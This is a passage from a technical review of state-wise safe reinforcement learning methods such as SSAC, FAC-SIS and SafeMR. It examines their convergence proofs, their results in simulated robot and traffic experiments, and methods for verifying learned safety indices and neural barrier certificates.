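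| λ_max above every finite multiplier | Keeps states with a safe action below the cap | The list of FAC-SIS settings does not include λ_max |

Ma and colleagues argue that a bounded error in the critics does not prevent convergence. But it does change where training converges. If the safety critic's estimate is 0.02 too low at some state, the trained policy can exceed the constraint's limit by 0.02 at that state.

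The SSAC paper gives the step-size condition as β_θ = o(β_ξ), which makes the policy learn more slowly than the multipliers. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the multiplier network is described in the text as learning much more slowly, the proof relies on the policy having already settled when the multipliers move, and the FAC-SIS paper gives the reverse condition. Taken literally, the printed condition describes a different algorithm, in which the multipliers reach their maximum wherever the constraint is violated before the policy responds.

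SSAC's actual settings do not match either version. If we divide each learning rate by its update interval, as before, the policy's rate starts at 2.4 times the multipliers' rate and ends slightly below it.

### Conditions missing from the list

Both proofs rely on a theorem from Vivek Borkar's textbook on stochastic approximation. In its standard form, the theorem requires the fast variable to have a single resting point for each setting of the slow one, and this point must vary smoothly with the setting. A policy network can break the first condition because it can have many local minima. Even the one-step braking example breaks the second, because with k = 2 the best response jumps from no braking to full braking at λ ≈ 4.88, which is the correct multiplier. The bonus for randomness smooths this jump, but the papers do not show that it smooths it enough for the theorem to apply.

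The index parameters may also never converge. SSAC's proof requires all weights to stay inside a bounded set. For FAC-SIS, Ma and colleagues drop this requirement for the policy because they clip the gradients, and they do not bound the index parameters either. Clipping limits the size of each update but not how far the parameters can move in total. For example, if the sample contained only the 2 m braking state, k would rise forever, more and more slowly, and the local minimum ζ* that the FAC-SIS proof assumes would not exist.

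A more serious gap concerns the multiplier network. To show that the limit satisfies the constraints, Ma and colleagues suppose that some state s still has a positive excess. They then write the gradient for the multiplier network as

f(s) · g(s, π*(s)) · ∇_ξ λ(s) ≠ 0

which contradicts the assumption that training has come to rest. But the real gradient is an average over all states, and contributions from different states can cancel.

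Suppose the network can only represent multipliers of the form λ = ξ₁ + ξ₂v, where v is the speed. Three equally common states have speeds of 1, 2 and 3 m/s and excesses of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1. The gradient for ξ₁ is the average excess, (0.1 − 0.2 + 0.1)/3, and the gradient for ξ₂ is the average of excess times speed, (0.1 − 0.4 + 0.3)/3. Both are zero, so the multipliers stop changing even though two of the three states break the constraint.

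The proof works if λ can change at one state without changing anywhere else, as in a table with one entry per state. In the feasible actor-critic paper, Ma and colleagues assume a policy with "infinite fitting power" in one of their proofs, but the SSAC and FAC-SIS theorems include no such assumption for the multiplier network. A network with two hidden layers of 256 units is much more flexible than a straight line, so the cancellation may be small in practice, but the theorem does not bound it.

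Because the policy is stochastic, the penalty also averages the excess over the actions the policy might take, so a harmless action can offset a dangerous one at the same state.

Zhang and colleagues prove a stronger result for their augmented Lagrangian method with a fixed constraint function. The multipliers converge weakly to an optimal solution, meaning that their averages over states converge but their values at individual states may not. Any weak limit of the policies is globally optimal and satisfies every constraint. They explicitly assume exact function approximation, so the cancellation problem does not arise. They also assume that each policy update finds the exact minimum.

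The proofs also assume that the constraint function is convex in the policy, so that averaging two policies gives one at least as safe as the two are on average. This assumption fails in ordinary obstacle avoidance. If one policy steers left around a pillar and another steers right, both are safe, but their average drives straight into the pillar.

The proof also assumes that an optimal multiplier exists. The usual guarantee requires a policy whose costs are strictly below the constraint limits, but a discounted sum of 0/1 costs cannot go below a limit of zero. The experiments use a tolerance of 0.1, which provides some slack.

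In the feasible actor-critic paper, Ma and colleagues present a theorem that separate constraints at each state give at least as much reward as a single constraint on the average. This is hard to accept because they also prove that, if every starting state is feasible, any policy that satisfies the separate constraints also satisfies the average one. The average constraint therefore allows at least as many policies, so its best reward cannot be lower. The two theorems are compatible only if the rewards are equal, but in the paper's obstacle tasks the separate constraints reduced the return.

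### Why convergence does not make the index valid

Even if all these conditions held, the FAC-SIS theorem would only give a locally optimal index. A local minimum of J can have a positive value, which means that some sampled states still have no safe action. In the braking example, suppose half the sampled vehicles are at 2 m and half at 4.05 m, all closing at 3 m/s. Under full braking, J depends on k as follows:

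| k | Excess at 2 m | Excess at 4.05 m | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.100 | none | 0.050 |
| 0.986 | 0.093 | none | 0.046 |
| 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.040 | 0.065 |
| 1.017 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 1.45 | none | none | 0 |

Gradient descent on J from k = 1 stops at a local optimum, k = 0.986, but the index with this k is invalid at 2 m.

If J reaches zero, the index is valid only on the sampled states, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The invariance proof still applies to the final policy's trajectories, even if the index is invalid elsewhere, if σ is not negative and the policy satisfies the condition at every state it can reach from its starting states. But reaching J = 0 on a finite sample does not prove that the policy satisfies the condition at all those states, because the sample can miss rare ones. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* notes that checking long-term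 feasibility state by state is intractable in high-dimensional spaces, so it has to be established by theoretical analysis.

Training may not minimise J, because the optimal return changes with φ and the envelope theorem does not make it constant. An approximate version of the equivalence between L′ and J holds if the saddle-point problem is solved exactly for each index. The index that minimises L′ then has a J at most R/λ_max above the lowest possible value, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest expected return that any policy can earn. Any larger increase in the penalty would outweigh the largest possible gain in return. With γ = 0.99 and a reward that varies by up to 2 per step, R can be as large as 200, so λ_max would have to be 20,000 for the bound to be 0.01. The bound applies only to the global minimum of L′, which gradient descent may not find.

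### No bound on violations during training

The convergence theorems describe what happens as the number of updates goes to infinity. They give no rate of convergence and no limit on the number of collisions along the way. Ma and colleagues say in the SSAC paper that they cannot guarantee zero violations during training.

The agent's randomness alone rules out a strict safety guarantee for these algorithms. The policy draws its actions from a squashed Gaussian, which gives some probability to every range of available actions. Near an obstacle, where a whole range of actions is unsafe, the agent may choose an unsafe one even if its average action is correct.

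A theorem about training would have to control the error ε from the first step, at every state the agent visits. With a valid index, it would be enough to keep ε below both η and σ. There are several possible starting points for such a proof:

- **A safe starting policy.** Each update would have to be small enough that the excess could not grow beyond ε before new data confirmed that the policy was still safe. The exploration noise would need a limit too.
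- **A model with a known error.** If the model predicts φ(s′) to within ε, the agent can reject any action whose predicted energy comes within ε of the permitted maximum. The proof must also show that some action always passes this stricter test.
- **A certificate that is valid from the start.** This still requires a way to find a safe action at each step. Zhao and colleagues use a simulator that they can query, and prove forward invariance for the resulting system.

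FAC-SIS has an additional difficulty because its index changes during training. A vehicle 4 m away and closing at 3 m/s has φ = 0 when k is 1, but φ = 1.35 when k has risen to 1.45. An agent whose policy kept the energy at or below zero under the old index can therefore be at high energy under the new one, where the invariance proof no longer applies. A guarantee for joint training would require either that every index update leave the agent's current state at low energy, or that the index change only between episodes and each episode start from a state that is safe under the new index.

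## Simulation experiments: violations during and after training

SSAC, FAC-SIS and SafeMR all finish training with zero violations in their published experiments on simulated robot tasks. The agents break the safety specification while they are learning, mainly at the start, and none of the three papers reports how many times. Results are weaker in simulated traffic, where a policy trained with an energy function and a state-dependent multiplier crashed or left the road in almost a third of episodes on a highway with light traffic.

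### What Safety Gym measures

The researchers tested all three methods in Safety Gym, which OpenAI announced in *Safety Gym* (2019) as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while training. A robot moves around a flat arena whose layout changes randomly every episode, so it can't memorise a safe route. In the versions used here, which *AutoCost* (2023) describes, the robot has to reach a marked area (Goal) or push a box into one (Push). Hazards are dangerous patches of ground that the robot can drive across, and pillars are solid objects that it can hit. SSAC controlled the Point robot, which has one motor for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards.

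The simulator returns reward and cost as separate numbers. The cost is a fixed amount for each step on which the robot is in a hazard or touching a pillar, and zero otherwise. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend that researchers report the final policy's reward, its cost, and the average cost per step over all of training, which they call the cost rate. They insist that the cost rate include everything the agent did while learning, not just separate test episodes. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) also uses one cost measure for evaluation and another for training.

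A cost rate that keeps falling towards zero means that violations have nearly stopped, but there may have been many of them earlier in training. For example, if a robot spends 2,000 of its first 100,000 steps in hazards and never enters one again, its cost rate is 2% after those 100,000 steps, 0.2% after a million and 0.02% after ten million.

The total cost also doesn't show how violations are spread out. A robot that touches a hazard for one step in each of fifty episodes has the same total as a robot that stays in one for fifty steps. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) argues that the usual benchmark metrics either ignore safety during training or give only a general impression of it, and proposes tracking the longest run of consecutive costly steps. It also warns that an agent may learn to end episodes early where that is possible, which lowers the total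 cost without making the behaviour safer.

### Finished policies

Ma and colleagues trained SSAC in four Safety Gym environments with different types and sizes of obstacle, with five independent training runs (random seeds) in each. They compared it with three standard constrained methods. Two, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, each add a single multiplier to a widely used learning algorithm. The third, constrained policy optimization (CPO), calculates a new penalty weight at every update. All three had a cost threshold of zero.

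SSAC's episode costs fell to zero in all four environments and stayed there, while the other methods settled at small but positive costs. SSAC earned less reward, partly because some of the other methods took shorter routes across hazards. A fourth method, which used a safety filter, earned rewards similar to SSAC's.

The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of counts. Each point averages the last 20 episodes of each of five runs, or 100 episodes in total. Costs cannot be negative, so an average of zero means that none of the 100 had a violation. A single zero point is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per episode, at 95% confidence. The curves stay at zero for many successive points, so the real bound is tighter, but it can't be calculated without the number of episodes. The difference between one collision in 100 episodes and one in 10,000 matters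 for a car, though it may not matter much for a robot vacuum.

SSAC used a fixed index, whose parameters Ma and colleagues chose with a design rule that guarantees a safe action at every state. These runs therefore test whether the agent can learn a policy that obeys a good index, but not whether it can find such an index.

Ma and colleagues tested FAC-SIS in six environments with five seeds, comparing it with the same three constrained methods at a threshold of zero. They also ran their algorithm with the index held fixed, once with the original index φ0 and once with the handcrafted index. These two runs are the most informative part of the comparison because they differ from FAC-SIS only in the index.

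The agent with the original index was less safe than all the other methods, even those that learned from collision costs. The handcrafted index did much better but still had some violations in the environments with obstacles of size 0.30. FAC-SIS reached zero violations in all six environments.

The failure of φ0 fits the braking example, where a rule based on distance alone warns too late. Zhao and colleagues found the same problem in the simulator. They checked each available action in a randomly chosen unsafe state and found that none lowered a distance-only index. When the index also included closing speed, some actions lowered it, and the number of such actions grew with k.

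The failure of the handcrafted index is more surprising, since it has the same k and n as SSAC's index and a much larger safety margin. It possibly fails because the extra margin makes the decrease condition harder to satisfy. For n = 2, a robot closing at speed v from distance d must brake at about 2dv/k to keep its energy from rising. A larger σ moves the zero-energy boundary outwards, where d is larger and the robot must brake harder. At 1 m/s with an illustrative d_min of 0.3 m, the boundary is at 1.06 m for σ = 0.04 and at 1.18 m for σ = 0.3, so the required braking rises from 2.1 to 2.4 m/s². Larger obstacles also push the boundary outwards, which is at least consistent with failures only at size 0.30. The effect is small, though, and may not be the whole explanation.

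On Push tasks, FAC-SIS earned about as much reward as the other methods. On Goal tasks, both FAC-SIS and the handcrafted index gave up reward for safety, because the shortest path to a goal often runs through a hazard. In the two environments that Ma and colleagues report in an appendix, FAC-SIS earned more reward than the handcrafted index.

With only five seeds per environment, the share of runs that would reach zero violations in general could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence, even if all five runs do. Pooling all 30 FAC-SIS runs raises this lower bound to about 90%, provided the six environments are similar enough.

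### Violations while the policy is learning

Ma and colleagues say that SSAC had only a few violations during training, all in the initial stage, but that they cannot guarantee zero. They list these early violations as a limitation. They suggest that training without any violations might be possible from a well-chosen starting policy, and they propose training the safety critic before the agent acts in the real world.

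Training the critic in advance would probably help. The excess is informative long before a collision, so a robot could collect useful data by driving slowly near obstacles. But even with an accurate critic, the policy in the braking example with k = 2 coasts until the multiplier passes 4.88. The multipliers would also have to start high, or the policy would have to know how to brake already.

Ma and colleagues report that FAC-SIS had the lowest cost rate of all the methods in every environment. The cost rate combines violations during training with those of the finished policy, so which method does best depends on when the researchers stop counting. For example, after a million steps, the robot with 2,000 early violations and none afterward has a higher cost rate than a robot that continues to violate the constraint on 0.1% of steps, which has 1,000 violations. After ten million steps, the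 second robot has 10,000 violations, and the first has one-fifth of its cost rate. For a physical robot that has to survive its training, the cumulative number of violations over the first hours would be more useful than the rate at the end.

If training takes place entirely in simulation, early violations do no harm, and a policy that is safe at the end may be enough. Ray and colleagues built their benchmark for agents that have to learn in the real world, because they expected some problems, especially those involving people, to be too hard to simulate well. The published results for SSAC and FAC-SIS are much stronger evidence that these methods suit training in simulation than that they suit learning in the real world.

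Some model-based methods aim at the second use. *SafeDreamer* (2023) reports that an agent planning with a learned model of its surroundings behaves safely from the beginning of training. The paper also notes that in Safety-Gymnasium the agent starts each episode in a safe region, away from obstacles. This makes a safe start easier for any method, and it means the tasks mostly test whether an agent can stay safe and rarely test whether it can recover from danger.

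### How much reward SafeMR recovers

SafeMR adds a penalty on unnecessarily high energy, so its main test is whether it earns more reward without new violations. Zheng and colleagues ran it in four environments with five seeds each. The table compares its average return with the highest return among the other methods that reached zero violations.

| Environment | SafeMR | Best other safe method | Gain |
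|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, pillars of size 0.15 | 10.03 | 9.29 | 8% |
| Goal, pillars of size 0.30 | 8.80 | 6.92 | 27% |
| Push, hazards of size 0.15 | 1.64 | 1.02 | 61% |
| Push, hazards of size 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.87 | 38% |

Zheng and colleagues report a gain of 10.2% in the first environment, but their returns of 10.034 and 9.286 give 8.1%. The mistake may be a single digit in the higher return, since 10.234 would give 10.2%.

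SafeMR came out ahead in all four environments, but the percentages exaggerate the differences between tasks. The 61% gain on the easier Push task is 0.62 points of return, which is less than the 8% gain of 0.75 points. Zheng and colleagues plot 95% confidence bands around their training curves but report the returns only as averages, so the printed numbers alone don't show whether the smallest gain would hold with another five seeds.

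The competitors in the table include FAC-SIS and, in some environments, the handcrafted index. The three standard constrained methods all earned more reward than SafeMR but kept violating the constraint. Zheng and colleagues exclude them because they consider a policy without a safety guarantee meaningless for this problem. This exclusion is fair for a task with a strict safety requirement, but it makes the result sensitive to what counts as zero violations.

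The experiments in the first environment also varied the penalty weights a and b. All three settings earned more reward than FAC-SIS, and violations fell to zero in each. The SafeMR results include return and cost per episode but no cost rate, so they add little to the evidence on safety during training.

### Is it the index or the multiplier?

The standard constrained methods in these comparisons learned from a cost incurred only on contact, while SSAC, FAC-SIS and SafeMR learned from an energy function that includes the distance to the obstacle and the closing speed. The policies probably had similar inputs, since Safety Gym provides lidar and speedometer readings to any agent. The new methods also build on soft actor-critic, which reuses old data, while the standard ones learn only from fresh data. The two groups therefore differed in at least three ways: the training signal, the multiplier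 and the underlying algorithm.

The run with the original index used the same multiplier network and underlying algorithm as FAC-SIS, and its signal rose gradually with proximity, yet it was the least safe method of all. So neither a multiplier for every state nor a smoother signal made up for a bad index. The index in FAC-SIS also included closing speed, and its parameters suited the robot.

These papers don't include the opposite test, a single multiplier applied to the positive excesses of a good index. If an agent trained this way also reached zero violations, the multiplier network would be unnecessary for these tasks. The best evidence that the network matters comes from the earlier feasible actor-critic experiments, but those used accumulated cost and no safety index. *AutoCost* explores the idea that the signal is the main problem by automatically searching for an additional cost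 that leads a constrained agent to zero violations.

The standard methods are also inconsistent baselines, because their relative performance varies between studies. Ray and colleagues found that CPO did poorly in Safety Gym compared with the Lagrangian methods. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* reports the opposite on a circle-following task from Safety-Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25. After training, CPO averaged a cost of 13 per episode and TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 75. CPO was the only one of the five methods compared that met the limit.

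Their behaviour is even less predictable with a threshold of zero. At that threshold, PPO-Lagrangian had few violations but almost no reward in Ganai and colleagues' experiments, whereas in Ma and colleagues' experiments it had persistent violations and more reward than SSAC. When costs are nonnegative and the threshold is zero, the multiplier can only rise, so the outcome probably depends on how fast it rises and how long training lasts. A different learning rate might have given the competitors in the SSAC paper fewer violations and much less reward.

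The geometry is also simple. The index formula suits a compact robot among round obstacles, where the danger depends mostly on the distance to the nearest one. Safety Gym also includes a four-legged robot with twelve joint controls, for which closing speed would be a much rougher guide to what the robot can do in the next second.

### A simulated intersection

Ma and colleagues also tested a harder geometry, a real road intersection modelled in the traffic simulator SUMO with random traffic. The car had to follow a reference path and lost reward for drifting off it and for abrupt control. It could brake at up to 3 m/s² and accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s². They represented each vehicle by two circles, which gave four distance constraints for every nearby vehicle, and the multiplier network produced a separate multiplier for each constraint.

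They trained the policy entirely in simulation and then moved it to a computer made for autonomous vehicles. In this hardware-in-the-loop test, the simulator sent observations to the computer at each step, and the computer sent back steering and acceleration commands. The test checks that the trained network runs correctly on the real controller, but the roads, tyres and other drivers are still simulated.

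SSAC followed the path about as well as the standard constrained methods. Most of its violations came early in training, and after that its cumulative cost barely rose, while that of the other methods kept climbing. In recorded examples of a left turn, SSAC's car either slowed slightly and passed an oncoming vehicle or braked harder and waited for it. CPO's car drove through quickly and hit the oncoming vehicle. These selected examples illustrate the difference between the methods but don't measure how large it is.

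A cost rate of about 0.5% remained, which Ma and colleagues attribute to a flaw in the simulator. They saw other vehicles occasionally drive into SSAC's car after it had stopped, and changing a caution setting in SUMO did not fix this. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the cost rate converges to zero, which is hard to reconcile with the remaining 0.5%.

How serious the remaining 0.5% is depends on whether it is a share of steps or of episodes. Episodes lasted up to 200 steps, so if it is a share of steps, as in Safety Gym, a full episode would contain one step with a violation on average, although a single long contact could account for many of these steps. If it is a share of episodes, one episode in 200 had a violation. Even that rate would be far too high for a vehicle that crosses several intersections a day.

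The explanation is plausible, but the policy may still be partly at fault, since a better one might not have stopped the car in the path of turning traffic. If no action could have prevented the contact, those states had no safe action, and the index was not valid for this traffic. Either way, the method's assumption that a safe action always exists did not hold in practice. It would help to know how often other vehicles hit the cars driven by the competing methods, since they used the same simulator.

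Ma and colleagues then added random noise to the observations to simulate imperfect sensors. At the highest of four noise levels, the standard deviation was 0.2 m in each coordinate of the other vehicles' positions, 0.2 m/s in their speeds and 5.6 degrees in their headings. The excess over the decrease condition varied more as the noise grew, but its maximum stayed at zero, so the car still obeyed the condition.

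This result is better than the index alone would suggest. With k = 1, an error of 0.2 m/s in the closing speed shifts the energy by 0.2, five times the built-in margin σ of 0.04. A policy that drove right on the boundary would presumably have crossed it occasionally. The trained policy must have kept some extra distance from the boundary, or the noise must have averaged out over successive steps. White noise is the easier case because its errors can cancel, unlike those of a sensor that consistently places other cars 0.2 m too far away.

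### A simulated highway

Fischer and colleagues presented their highway study at a conference in 2023 and posted it online in December 2025. They work at two research institutes in Karlsruhe, and none of them belongs to the groups behind SSAC, FAC-SIS and SafeMR. Their study is therefore the closest thing to an outside test of a safety index with a state-dependent multiplier, but unlike SSAC, their version uses a summed cost and PPO.

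The car drove on a three-lane road with a target speed of 25 m/s. The other vehicles never changed lanes and reacted to the car only once it entered their lane. An episode counted as a failure if the car collided or left the road, and otherwise ended after 400 steps. The experiment compared the trained policy with model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the car to repeatedly plan a short stretch of driving. It also tested a combination of the two, in which the policy proposes a trajectory and MPC looks for a better one close to it.

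| Method | Failures, light traffic | Failures, dense traffic | Average speed, light / dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 30.8% | 54.0% | 23.1 / 22.5 m/s |
| MPC alone | 62.5% | 78.8% | 24.4 / 24.8 m/s |
| Trained policy with MPC | 21.5% | 35.3% | 24.6 / 24.5 m/s |

With 1,000 test episodes per setting, these percentages are accurate to about three points, so the differences between the tested policies are real. The percentages don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

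In light traffic, the policy failed about half as often as MPC alone. It also failed less often than ordinary PPO, which has no safety constraint, during almost all of training, and by the end PPO's failure rate was more than twice as high. So the energy function and the multiplier made driving safer, but the policy's failure rate stayed far from zero both during and after training.

The starting positions may be part of the reason. The simulator placed the car and the other traffic at random, with random speeds, and a car that starts close behind a much slower one may be unable to avoid failure. But the combined method got through 78.5% of episodes in light traffic, so failure was unavoidable from at most about 21.5% of starts, and at least about nine of the policy's 31 failures per hundred episodes were avoidable. In dense traffic, the same calculation gives at least about 19 avoidable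 failures out of 54. The true numbers are probably higher, because the combined method surely made mistakes too.

This study also shows that a low cost rate per step can mean a high risk per episode. In light traffic, the policy's cost rate was 0.0009, or 0.09% of steps. Episodes lasted 348 steps on average and ended at the first failure, so this rate corresponds to a failure in 31% of episodes. SSAC's cost rate at the intersection was more than five times as high, but the two rates are not directly comparable because one collision there could add cost at several steps.

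It is still unclear why SSAC reached zero violations in Safety Gym while the highway policy did not. Two obvious possible explanations are the index, whose validity Fischer and colleagues did not prove, and the moving traffic. Safety Gym's hazards and pillars are stationary, whereas a car on a highway can satisfy the decrease condition with respect to one vehicle while another approaches from behind.

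### Comparisons by other groups

SSAC, FAC-SIS and SafeMR share several authors. Changliu Liu, a co-author of the first two, also helped to develop the filter that SSAC is compared with and the index formula that all of them use. Such overlap is normal in a small field and no sign of bad results, but it means that the same people chose the environments, tuned the baselines and decided what to plot. No unrelated group appears to have published a comparison that includes any of the three.

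The closest available test is of the predecessor method, feasible actor-critic, which Ganai and colleagues at the University of California San Diego compared with their own method, RESPO. They used six tasks from three simulators, including a drone flying in a circle and a two-legged running robot, and set the cost limit to zero. Feasible actor-critic kept costs low but was generally too cautious, which reduced its reward. A method constrained by a control barrier function behaved similarly.

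A limit of zero would explain the excess caution, because multipliers can then only rise. SSAC's multipliers can also fall, so the loss of reward in the San Diego result may not carry over to the methods based on a safety index. The result still supports the claim that multiplier networks can keep violations low.

In the same experiments, reachability constrained reinforcement learning also used a multiplier network but did not keep violations low. On a task where the robot must press the right buttons among moving obstacles, it earned slightly more reward than RESPO but accumulated more than three times as many violations. On other tasks it swung between high reward with high cost and low reward with low cost. The oscillation that Zhang and colleagues found in multiplier networks may be part of the reason, because a multiplier that repeatedly falls too low will repeatedly allow violations.

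RESPO had no violations on one running task and low but positive costs on several others. Ganai and colleagues say that limiting violations during training remains an open problem.

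## Tests of whether a learned certificate is valid

A robot can complete every test run without a collision even though its certificate is invalid. Ma and colleagues simulated 100 trajectories with the handcrafted index and 100 with an index that FAC-SIS had not yet improved. The robot never entered the hazard, but in 30 trajectories of the first group and 15 of the second, it passed through a state where no action satisfied the decrease condition.

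A collision count reflects only one policy and the states it visits, but validity depends on the actions available in every state. With k = 0.5 in the braking example, full braking can stop the energy from rising only at speeds up to 1.1 m/s. A policy that never exceeds 1 m/s would never crash or break the decrease condition, but the index would still be invalid at 3 m/s. A collision doesn't prove that the index is invalid either, because there may have been a safe action that the policy didn't take. A direct test must check whether each state has an available action that satisfies the decrease condition.

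### Counting breaches of the decrease condition

Ma and colleagues first counted how many times per episode the policy violated the decrease condition in Safety Gym. They compared the learned index with three others, namely φ0, the handcrafted index, and the fixed index from SSAC, which comes from a design rule. With the learned and SSAC indices, the count fell to almost zero and stayed there. Violations continued with φ0 and the handcrafted index, even after the policy had converged.

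The design-rule index is a control. The same algorithm came close to zero breaches with this index, which should be valid, so the persistent breaches with φ0 and the handcrafted index probably come from the indices rather than from poor training.

A count of zero is evidence about the visited states, since an action that satisfies the condition proves that such an action exists. However, this test checks each index only against its own rule, so an index with σ = −10 would have a count of zero even if the vehicle crashed.

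### Trying every action

For the second test, Ma and colleagues built a small arena with a goal, one round hazard and a robot that can turn and accelerate. They divided the states and actions into a fine grid, tried every action at every state, and marked a state as infeasible if no action satisfied the condition. They compared the infeasible states with those the robot visited under three rules for placing the robot and the hazard at the start.

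The two groups overlapped only slightly when plotted by distance and its rate of change. Ma and colleagues conclude that nearly all visited states were feasible, but they don't quantify the overlap. The true overlap may be smaller than the plot suggests, because two states with different headings can appear at the same point.

A grid can also miss infeasible states that lie between or beyond its points. With k = 1 in the braking example, full braking fails only above 2.1 m/s. If the vehicle's top speed were 2.2 m/s, a grid with speeds of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 m/s would include none of the speeds at which it fails.

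Making the grid finer soon requires a lot of computation. With 50 values per variable, the grid has 6.25 million states for four state variables and about 39 trillion for eight. The search also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, which FAC-SIS itself does not need.

A high multiplier can serve as a warning that takes less computation, because λ(s) should rise to its cap where no safe action exists. Fischer and colleagues take a multiplier above a set threshold as a sign that a state is unsafe, and Zhang and colleagues report that their multipliers identify risk well. But the multiplier network is trained on the same sample as the policy, so it is least reliable at unvisited states, where an independent check would be most useful.

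### Comparison with the largest safe set

The third test uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. For each state on a grid, it calculates the worst value of φ0 that the system must eventually reach, even under the safest possible control. The states where this value is at most zero form the largest set that any controller can make forward invariant.

Ma and colleagues compared this set with the learned index's low-energy set at three robot headings. The learned set lay inside the largest safe set each time, so it contained no inevitably unsafe states in those slices. The starting index's low-energy set did contain some. The learned set was smaller than necessary, which they attribute partly to the limited shapes the index formula can take.

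This comparison would expose the index with σ = −10, which the breach count would miss. But it can't establish validity, because a set can lie inside the largest safe set without being forward invariant. In the braking example, any k of at least 0.75 passes this test for speeds up to 3 m/s, but validity requires at least 1.45. With k = 1, the vehicle 4 m away and closing at 3 m/s can stop in time, but its energy rises above zero before it stops.

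### One hundred trajectories for each index

In the fourth test, a trajectory was successful if the robot stayed out of the hazard and never reached a state without a safe action. The tracking error measures how well the robot carried out its task, and lower values are better.

| Index | Entered the hazard | Met a state with no safe action | Successful | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original index φ0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | not given |
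| Handcrafted | 0% | 30% | 70% | 3.528 |
| Before learning | 0% | 15% | 85% | 2.974 |
| Learned by FAC-SIS | 0% | 1% | 99% | 3.378 |
| Built by the design rule | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.456 |

The improvement from 85% to 99% is too large to plausibly be due to sampling chance, though the difference between 99% and 100% could easily be. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as about 4.7% for the learned index and 3% for the design-rule index.

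Ma and colleagues point out that the learned index had a slightly lower tracking error than the design-rule index. They don't discuss the index's error before learning, which was the lowest of all. Learning made the index more nearly valid, but the robot then tracked its target less closely.

The handcrafted index did worse than every other index except φ0, again possibly because its larger margin makes the decrease condition harder to satisfy. Its energy is always 0.26 higher than the design-rule index's.

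This constant difference conflicts with part of the reachability test if the starting index there was the handcrafted one, as Ma and colleagues say. Every state with low energy under the handcrafted index has an energy of −0.26 or less under the design-rule index. If the design-rule index is valid, neither low-energy set can contain an inevitably unsafe state, yet the paper reports such states in the handcrafted index's set. The figure may have used different parameters or a different robot model, or the design-rule index may not be valid for this robot, but the published details are not enough to tell which.

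### The remaining 1%

Ma and colleagues suggest that the one failure occurred because the test arena produced different states from the index's training environments. In the braking example, training with almost no speeds above 2.9 m/s could leave k at 1.4, and faster vehicles in a test would then reach states with no safe action. Training might also have stopped too early or at a local minimum, and one failed trajectory isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

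Even a perfect score would establish validity only on the states visited. Each trajectory in the arena lasted at most 120 steps, so 100 trajectories cover at most 12,000 states. This may be enough for a finished policy that stays in familiar conditions. But a new task or an external push can take the robot to unchecked states. So can reusing the index with another controller, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a certificate.

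### SafeMR's aircraft test

Zheng and colleagues ran a similar containment test with two simulated aircraft, one of which had to avoid the other by turning. The state consisted of their relative position and heading. For each of three indices, they plotted the unsafe set, where energy is high, and compared it with a numerical solution for the true unsafe set.

SafeMR's unsafe set was smaller than that of FAC-SIS and still covered the true one, so the aircraft had more room to manoeuvre. The handcrafted index can be rejected because it left part of the true unsafe set uncovered and so labelled some inevitably unsafe states as safe. Covering the true set does not prove that SafeMR's index is valid, just as passing the reachability test does not prove that k = 1 is valid in the braking example.

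Zheng and colleagues also checked the three parameter sets that SafeMR learned in one Safety Gym environment against the design rule, and all three passed. This is stronger evidence than sampling because the rule covers every state that meets its assumptions. This check was possible only because SafeMR uses an index formula that already had a design rule.

### Exact verification of neural barriers

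A proof must also cover the states between the samples. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this for barriers built from ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network consists of many linear pieces joined at creases. The method requires the equations of motion, which must be linear in the control input.

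By Nagumo's theorem, it is enough to check the boundary of the safe set. The algorithm divides the state space into boxes and keeps those that the boundary might cross. It then lists the linear pieces inside these boxes and discards any that don't touch the boundary. For each remaining piece, an optimiser searches for a state where no permitted input keeps the system inside the safe set.

The creases between linear pieces need a separate check. One example in the paper has a diamond-shaped safe set and an input that can push only sideways. On the right-hand slope, a push to the left keeps the system inside, and on the left-hand slope, a push to the right does. At the top corner, the system is moving straight up, so no sideways push can stop it from leaving. The barrier is therefore invalid, even though every linear piece passes on its own.

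The running times show how quickly the problem grows:

| System | State variables | Neurons in each hidden layer | Linear pieces checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux, a standard test system | 2 | 512 | 1,150 | 10 minutes |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree trunk | 3 | 64 | 6,545 | 3.3 hours |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 8 | 270 | 1.5 minutes |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 32 | 207,405 | 3.9 hours |
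| Eight-dimensional test system | 8 | 16 | 37 | 35 seconds |

This method doesn't depend on a particular policy, as a breach count does. An older type of check rejected one of the aircraft barriers because the chosen controller violated the condition at one state. Zhang and colleagues found that another permitted input satisfied the condition there, so the violation was due to the controller, not the barrier.

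Later work has reduced the computation that verification needs. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) trains the barrier to have fewer linear pieces along the edge, which leaves less to check. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for validity and an algorithm that can prove or refute a certificate. But according to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (November 2026), most methods still assume full knowledge of the system and rely on solvers whose running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

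The barriers in the 2023 experiments came from other training methods, and nobody appears to have used this approach to verify a certificate trained with a multiplier network. The FAC-SIS index would be easier to verify in one respect, because it is a formula with three parameters rather than a network. With the equations of motion, an engineer could check directly whether a safe action always exists. Proving that the trained policy always chooses one would be much harder. ReLU methods do not apply to the policy network, which uses a smooth activation function.

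### Guarantees from sampled transitions

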